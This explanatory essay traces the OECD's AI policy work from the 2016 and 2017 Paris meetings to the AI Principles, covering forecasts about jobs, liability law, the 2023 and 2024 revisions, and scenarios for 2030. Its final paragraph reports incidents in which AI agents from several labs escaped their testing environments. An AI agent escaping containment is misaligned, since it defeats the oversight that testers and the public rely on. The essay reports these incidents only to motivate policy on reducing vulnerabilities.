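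Using the same questions for people and machines was a good idea, since most people who make claims about "human-level" AI don't say which humans they mean. The weakness was that Elliott relied on experts' estimates, and "close to reproducing" could still mean a long wait. The experts were right about the direction of progress, and language models now read and calculate well enough that the 2017 threshold looks low.

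But the result describes skills, and jobs consist of more than reading and arithmetic. A receptionist, for instance, may read no better than a machine and still spend most of the day on other tasks. The OECD's *Skills Summit 2018 Issues Paper* (2018) cites Elliott's related finding that 62% of workers used literacy every day at a level computers were close to reproducing. A week after the conference, however, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, Kiviniemi (2017), told another meeting that only 14% of jobs faced a high risk that machines would take over most of their tasks, while another 32% would change profoundly.

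Frank Levy, an emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the focus on the distant future distracted people from what was already happening. Technology had hurt low- and mid-skilled workers with repetitive jobs, and they remained at the highest risk. In many countries the shares of high-skilled and low-skilled jobs had grown while the share of routine jobs in the middle had shrunk. Levy expected that such upheaval could provoke severe political reactions, which would affect how fast AI spread.

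Christina Colclough of UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, also denied that the outcome was inevitable. She warned against "technological determinism" and urged employers and unions to discuss what future they wanted.

The optimists answered that people notice lost jobs more than new ones. Young Tae Kim, who headed the International Transport Forum, said AI would create many new jobs. James Hairston of Facebook's virtual reality company Oculus argued that AI also complements workers and could raise productivity as populations age. He wanted governments to invest in skills and make it easier for workers to move between jobs.

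Elliott agreed about skills, but pointed out that no large-scale education policy had ever brought even half of adults above the level computers had already reached. Hairston's remedy would therefore have to do what no such policy had done before. Kim's was also incomplete, because a new job helps a displaced worker only if that worker can do it. Elliott's reply was the strongest point of the session, and it suggests that income support and bargaining between employers and unions are at least as important as training.

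#### What happened to the forecasts

The 2016 forum had gone further than Levy and expected AI to "augment or replace" labour in highly educated professions, with radiology as the example. One of its speakers, Ezratty, listed doctors with cashiers and drivers among the repetitive jobs at risk. Kiviniemi's figures on breast cancer detection supported "augment". Pathologists working alone had an error rate of 3.5% and machines alone 7.5%, but together they reached 0.5%. Hospitals still employ radiologists ten years after the forum, so AI has not replaced them outright. It still could, since human partners help only while they catch errors that the machine misses.

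Mass unemployment had not arrived by 2024 either. A speaker at that year's World Policy Conference said that the OECD's *Digital Economy Outlook* acknowledged that the expected disruption of labour markets had not yet materialised. This supports Kiviniemi's view that people exaggerated the danger, at least for the first seven years. It is weaker evidence about 2026, because AI systems now do far more than the repetitive work that worried Levy. They also write, code and analyse, which are tasks for graduates, so the forum's choice of a highly educated profession was a better guide than Levy's concern with repetitive work.

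The OECD has used Elliott's approach of measuring AI against human abilities for longer than any of the job forecasts. It has developed AI capability indicators, which describe what AI can and cannot do in different areas of human performance. According to the programme of the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills Conference 2024* (2024), the OECD showed the scale for social interaction first and planned to release the full set in spring 2025. Elliott's test did not cover social interaction, though many jobs depend on it.

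### Who pays when a machine causes harm

Freeman, Ingels and Borges gave presentations on liability, and the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society* (2019) draws on all three. Freeman argued that different kinds of AI call for different policy responses. A government has to decide who should be liable, whether liability should require fault, and how a victim can prove anything about an opaque system.

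Ingels discussed the European Union's Product Liability Directive of 1985, which makes producers strictly liable for damage from defective products, meaning they must pay even if they were not negligent. The European Commission was reviewing the directive, and its preliminary view was that the model still broadly worked. But AI made the meaning of "product", "safety", "defect" and "damage" less certain, and the burden of proof harder to meet. For example, it was unclear whether software counted as a product, or whether a system that learned bad behaviour after its sale had been defective when the buyer got it.

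Borges argued that liability for driverless cars should follow control over the risk. In Borges's view, a passenger who only rides in the car cannot be at fault and the registered keeper cannot control what the car does, which leaves the manufacturer. Glance found that the discussion of accidents reached no real conclusion, though people expected carmakers to pay. Participants at the 2016 forum had already noted that Google had said it would accept liability for its own autonomous vehicles.

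In 2017, the European Parliament called for "electronic personhood" in a resolution that drew much criticism. In October 2020 it proposed a complete regulation on liability for operating AI systems, which *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* describes as far more mature. The Commission proposed its own directive on AI liability in 2022 and abandoned it in 2025.

A revision of the law Ingels had described did survive. The new Product Liability Directive of 2024 keeps strict liability and addresses most of the difficulties he raised. Software now counts as a product. Courts can consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective, and damage can include the loss of personal data files. A court may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. The rules apply to products that companies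 place on the market after 9 December 2026.

Borges's question has a less clear answer because the EU still has no uniform liability law specifically for driverless cars. Compulsory motor insurance compensates the victim, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The manufacturer may end up paying, as Borges wanted, but only if the insurer can get the car's data and win its claim.

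### Science fiction or a closing window

According to Zahn, company representatives warned policymakers against making policy for "science-fiction" and wanted governments to concentrate on what the technology could already do. Speakers noted that existing rules on safety, security and privacy still contained relevant concepts. Zahn, with a different emphasis, concluded that the coming years were a "critical window of opportunity", after which technical choices might become locked in and AI would be harder to govern.

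The companies had a reasonable case. Glance noted that the applications with the most impact in 2017 recognised patterns and were far from general intelligence. A detailed law about machines that did not exist would probably have regulated the wrong things. The EU's experience with product liability also supports the companies' case to some extent, since the EU did better by adapting an old law than by writing a special one for AI.

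But their advice took too little account of how long laws take. Nine years separate Ingels's presentation from the date the new liability rules apply. In that time AI went from recognising pets in photographs to writing software and holding conversations. A government that had planned only for the AI of 2017 would have finished its work after the technology had changed greatly. The advice also suited companies that stood to gain from fewer rules in the meantime. The case for a limited window to act was stronger, even though nobody specified when it would close or which choices would become hard to reverse.

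### What the stakeholders asked for

In the final session, the OECD heard from the four groups that formally advise it on behalf of civil society, trade unions, business and the technical community. The account by CSISAC, the civil society council, covers the demands of three of these groups and gives most space to CSISAC's own.

Marc Rotenberg, speaking for CSISAC, warned that AI could increase polarisation and inequality, and called for attention to its effects on the public and on institutions. CSISAC called for algorithmic transparency to make AI democratically accountable. It also urged the OECD to quickly develop a comprehensive policy framework for AI, similar to its privacy guidelines, because companies and governments were deploying AI faster and faster.

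Anna Byhovskaya represented TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee. She wanted people to keep control of how AI developed and stressed the role of skills in equality for workers. She was also concerned about who owned the data and about a few firms dominating markets. These last two concerns went beyond the jobs session, where speakers had mostly discussed how AI would affect workers and said less about who would own it.

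ITAC, the technical community's committee, was more cautious about openness, saying that open access might not always be possible. It saw a use for standards and certification of algorithms, and wanted designers to build ethical values into systems from the start. Certification could partly reconcile ITAC's position with CSISAC's demand, because an independent examiner can inspect a system that its owner will not publish, but it would not satisfy people who want to see the reasons for decisions about their own lives.

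Frantz closed by saying there was a "consensus on the need for a broad base conversation with many stakeholders". This was much less than Rotenberg had asked for, since even people who opposed any new rules could agree to a conversation. CSISAC was more encouraged by the chair, who had called the OECD the right place to develop a policy framework.

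## From the meetings to the OECD AI Principles

On 20 December 2017, eight weeks after the Paris conference, the OECD and Japan's communications ministry ran a 90-minute workshop in Geneva at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations meeting. They gave it the same title as the conference, which makes the early meetings even easier to confuse. About 120 people came, according to the OECD's report.

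Bryson again called AGI a myth, and some participants again raised the idea of a basic income. Masahiko Tominaga, a Japanese vice-minister, presented his ministry's principles, now nine with the addition of "collaboration". Participants agreed that AI needed principles supported by governments, companies, civil society and researchers. But *Artificial Intelligence Holds Enticing Promise, Needs Framework, Say OECD, Microsoft, IEEE* (Saez, 2018) reported that Carolyn Nguyen of Microsoft wanted practical principles that engineers could apply, not high-level ones. Perset said the OECD would start its analysis in early 2018 and might work on a non-binding framework.

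In May 2018 the committee went further and agreed to form an expert group to scope principles. This group, AIGO, had more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society, universities and the technical community. It met in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019 and in Dubai that February. In October 2018, after the group's first meeting, Perset and Nishigata described its work as having three layers: general principles, operational principles for designing and running AI, and principles for government policy. The operational layer was the closest to what Nguyen had asked for, but the finished text has no separate layer of this kind. Some of that layer's likely content, such as keeping records of data and decisions, ended up under the general principle on safety.

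The committee turned AIGO's output into a draft and approved it at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. The OECD Council adopted the Recommendation on 22 May, with the support of 36 member countries and six other governments. In June the leaders of the G20, which includes China, India and Russia, welcomed AI principles drawn from the Recommendation. The OECD's book *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, which the committee had cleared in April, supplied the analysis.

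The analysis came about a year later than the timetable Carblanc gave at the 2016 forum, and the draft Recommendation came in March 2019 instead of during 2018. That is still fast for the OECD. The privacy guidelines took three years to go from a large symposium to adoption, while the AI Principles took 19 months.

### What the governments agreed

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has five principles for everyone involved with AI. Their original headings, with the main point of each, are:

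1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. People should use AI for ends that benefit humanity and the planet, such as reducing inequality.
2. Human-centred values and fairness. Those who build and run AI should respect human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, and put safeguards in place.
3. Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with AI, and be able to understand and challenge its results.
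4. Robustness, security and safety. Systems should work properly even under foreseeable misuse or in bad conditions.
5. Accountability. Those who build and run AI should answer for how it works and for respecting the other principles.

Five recommendations to governments follow:

1. Investing in AI research and development. This covers long-term public funding and open datasets.
2. Fostering a digital ecosystem for AI. Governments should widen access to infrastructure and to ways of sharing data and knowledge.
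3. Shaping an enabling policy environment for AI. Governments should let developers test systems in controlled settings, and should review existing rules.
4. Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation. Workers should get training, and support if they lose their jobs.
5. International co-operation for trustworthy AI. Governments should promote common technical standards and comparable measurements.

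Unlike Japan's draft, the OECD's principles also cover organisations that deploy or operate AI, so a bank that buys a credit-scoring system has responsibilities alongside the company that built it.

The duties are flexible, however, because four of the five principles depend on the context and on the "state of art". A company has to explain a decision only as well as current methods allow, which deals with the trade-off between accuracy and understandability that Webb described at the forum. But the company usually knows the most about what those methods allow, and it has a stake in how that is judged.

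### What carried over

The table compares the Recommendation with Japan's draft and with the main themes of the two meetings. A dash marks a subject that a text omits or that accounts of a meeting barely mention.

| Subject | Japan's draft, April 2016 | Forum, November 2016 | Conference, October 2017 | Recommendation, May 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | One principle | Among the strongest themes | Worry about opaque systems | Principle 3 |
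| Choice for users | One principle (user assistance) | "Off switches" for people who would rather not use AI | – | Only awareness of dealing with AI, in principle 3 |
| Human control | One principle (controllability) | Human intervention in dangerous situations | Machines that learn what people want | "Capacity for human determination", in principle 2 |
| Security and safety | Two principles | Malware, accidents and weapons | Existing safety rules | Principle 4 |
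| Privacy | One principle | Inferences about people | Privacy abuses | Part of principle 2 |
| Ethics | One principle | "Ethics by design" | Ethical values in design | Principle 2, as dignity and autonomy |
| Accountability | One principle | Robots as legal persons | Liability for accidents | Principle 5, without liability rules |
| Discrimination | – | Prejudice in data | Algorithmic discrimination | Principle 2 |
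| Jobs and skills | – | Education and retraining | A full session | Recommendation 4 |
| Redistribution | – | Universal income | – | A general aim of sharing benefits fairly |
| Prohibited uses | – | Autonomous weapons | – | – |
| AGI | – | The sharpest disagreement | Companies' warning about "science-fiction" | – |

Six of Japan's eight principles have a clear counterpart in the Recommendation. The other two, user assistance and controllability, appear only in part. The weakening of controllability matters more, because the Recommendation includes "capacity for human determination" only as an example of a safeguard.

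The Recommendation omits or barely addresses three subjects from the 2016 forum. The Council did not prohibit any use of AI, although the European Union later banned several in its AI Act. The Recommendation covers training and support for displaced workers but includes no redistribution like Hodes's universal income or Bryson's tax. Participants in Geneva were still discussing basic income in December 2017, so the idea was dropped sometime in the following 17 months. The Recommendation does not mention AGI, though its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include it.

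The Recommendation probably omits these subjects because 42 governments had to accept the text and people disagreed about them. A government that opposed a weapons ban or a universal income could sign it without changing its position. But the omissions also left governments without common guidance on some of the hardest questions.

### How much the meetings mattered

The OECD presents the meetings as the start of a process that led to the Principles. In the Recommendation's background note, it traces its AI work to the 2016 forum and the 2017 conference and writes that this work showed the need for a stable international policy environment. *Artificial Intelligence in Society* also builds on the conference, according to its foreword, which does not include the forum in its list of sources.

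At least one official who had followed the arguments in Paris was still there when the experts began scoping. Perset was a contact for the forum's summary, helped to organise the Geneva workshop and presented AIGO's work in 2018.

The OECD's own history may make the path to the Principles look more orderly than it was, and the meetings did not necessarily cause what followed. Japan had proposed principles seven months before the forum. In September 2017, a month before the conference, the G7's ministers declared a shared vision of "human-centric" AI, and Frantz wrote that they had given the OECD a mandate to support the international dialogue. AIGO then scoped the principles.

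Other organisations were drafting similar lists. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that sets technical standards, had close to 300 experts in 13 working groups, and issued the second version of its *Ethically Aligned Design* in December 2017. According to Zahn, speakers at the conference put forward the AI principles of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. AIGO's members could have drawn on these lists, rather than the OECD's meetings, for principles such as transparency and safety.

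The table also gives reason to doubt that the meetings shaped the content much. The forum's most distinctive proposals, such as a universal income and a ban on some uses, are absent from the Recommendation. Most of what remains could have come from Japan's draft. The main exception is the half addressed to governments, which covers jobs, education and research funding. Japan's draft did not cover these subjects and both meetings did, but they are ordinary subjects for the OECD, which might have added them anyway.

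The meetings probably had more influence on whether and when the OECD acted. Carblanc closed the forum by outlining a path to a Recommendation, when the G7 had agreed only to consider the implications of new technologies. The conference then gave civil society a chance to ask publicly for a framework, and seven months later the committee agreed to form AIGO. Japan would have kept pressing without either meeting, but would have found it harder to get 42 governments to agree by May 2019.

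### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

The Council's original 2019 definition of an AI system soon needed revision. It described a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". This fitted Bryson's view of AI as an artefact, and it had the same weakness when applied to large language models.

On 8 November 2023, the Council removed "human-defined" from the definition of an AI system and allowed objectives to be explicit or implicit. Under the new definition, a system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. The Council also added "content" to the possible outputs, to make clear that the Recommendation covers generative AI, and recognised that some systems continue to change after deployment.

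The Council revised the principles themselves on 3 May 2024. It added references to misinformation, deliberate and accidental misuse, intellectual property and environmental sustainability. It also restored much of what Japan had meant by controllability, an idea Takaichi had proposed in Takamatsu eight years earlier. Under the revised text, people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways.

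Under the revised transparency principle, developers and operators should now also tell people about a system's capabilities and limitations. But they need to give plain information about the data, factors and logic behind a result only "where feasible and useful", a condition absent from the 2019 text. People harmed by a result should still get enough information to challenge it, but a rejected loan applicant may struggle to challenge the decision if the bank decides that explaining its model is not feasible.

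The committee must next report on the Recommendation by May 2029, and at least once every ten years after that. It can report sooner, and it would need to, because the 2019 definition lasted less than five years.

### Can a non-binding text change anything?

An obvious objection to the Principles is that a government can adhere to them and then do nothing, without penalty. Under much of the text, governments need only "consider" or "promote" something, so failure is hard to prove. The Principles also lack a clause like the one in the privacy guidelines that gives countries grounds to restrict data flows to a partner that neglects those guidelines.

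The OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, a 2024 blog post, concedes that the Principles alone cannot shape trustworthy AI. It defends their non-binding form on the grounds that governments with different legal systems can adapt them at a manageable pace. In an outside analysis, *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, Giardini and Fritz (2024) called the Principles "a testament to international alignment on AI regulation".

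In a five-year review, the OECD (2024) told its Council that 46 countries had adhered to the AI Principles and that 41 of them had a national AI strategy. Only a few countries had one in 2017. The OECD's database held 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye had drawn on the Principles in their strategies, and Britain and Israel had reflected them in their own principles for AI. Including the European Union, the Principles now have 47 adherents.

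These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Governments report their own initiatives, and most would probably have written an AI strategy after ChatGPT even without the OECD. A count of initiatives also doesn't show whether any of them worked. The OECD (2026) has since published an index to track how countries carry out the Recommendation, but cautions that it is not an absolute measure of implementation.

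The definition of an AI system is better evidence, because other lawmakers adopted specific wording. The EU used the 2023 version in its AI Act, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, used it in the AI treaty it opened for signature in September 2024. The timing probably helped, since the OECD finished its revision a month before EU negotiators reached a deal on the Act. A definition determines which systems a law covers, so companies that sell in several countries benefit from a shared one. The EU wrote the Act's obligations and fines itself.

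The objection is right about enforcement, but the claim that the Principles change little is too strong. They have changed the vocabulary of binding law, much as the privacy guidelines did. There is less evidence that they have changed how companies build AI.

The Principles have also become a condition of joining the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which began in 2020 as a separate initiative to promote responsible AI, with 15 founding members. At a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024, GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work, and the OECD (2024) announced that the combined partnership would start with 44 countries. It now has 46 and the EU. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, a country that wants to join must adhere to the Recommendation and pay €20,000 a year, and it then takes part on an equal footing with OECD members. This gives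 governments outside the OECD more reason to sign the Recommendation than to implement it.

### AGI returns to the agenda

The OECD returned to AGI separately in 2023, when it set up an Expert Group on AI Futures that took up the subject along with other long-term questions. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024) records that the group discussed an OECD survey on future benefits, risks and solutions. Members also described futures they wanted and futures they feared, then worked through scenarios to see what governments might do to reach or avoid them (OECD, 2024).

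The Principles remained separate from this work. According to the 2024 blog post, they deal with "tangible" risks such as privacy violations, while the OECD examines hypothetical scenarios by other means. The organisers of the 2016 forum had drawn a similar line between applied AI and AGI, but the OECD now had people working on both sides of it.

In February 2026, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, set out four scenarios based on expert interviews, past trends and the OECD's capability indicators:

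- Progress stalls. AI does tasks that take people hours, but it remains unreliable and needs a lot of help.
- Progress slows. AI does well-defined tasks that take people hours or days.
- Progress continues. AI does many professional tasks on a computer that might take people a month.
- Progress accelerates. AI matches or surpasses people in cognitive tasks and pursues broad goals on its own, though most robots still lag behind people.

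Variants of the last scenario cover AGI and superintelligence. Hobbs and colleagues considered all four scenarios plausible but gave none a probability, because the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own forecasts. Although the paper does not represent the OECD's official views, Hobbs, Perset and their colleagues treated as plausible by 2030 what the OECD had placed in "a more distant future" ten years earlier.

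The paper covered evidence up to October 2025. By then, the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time had been doubling every seven months. The paper also noted that AI models had become predictably more capable as developers used more data and computing power, but that this trend was not guaranteed to continue.

The distinction between tangible and hypothetical risks has since become harder to maintain. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, an OECD blog post of 4 December 2026 by Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé, begins with recent incidents in which AI agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google escaped their testing environments. It argues that even before governments can estimate how likely such harms are, they should reduce society's vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread, and keep the ability to change course as they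 learn more.
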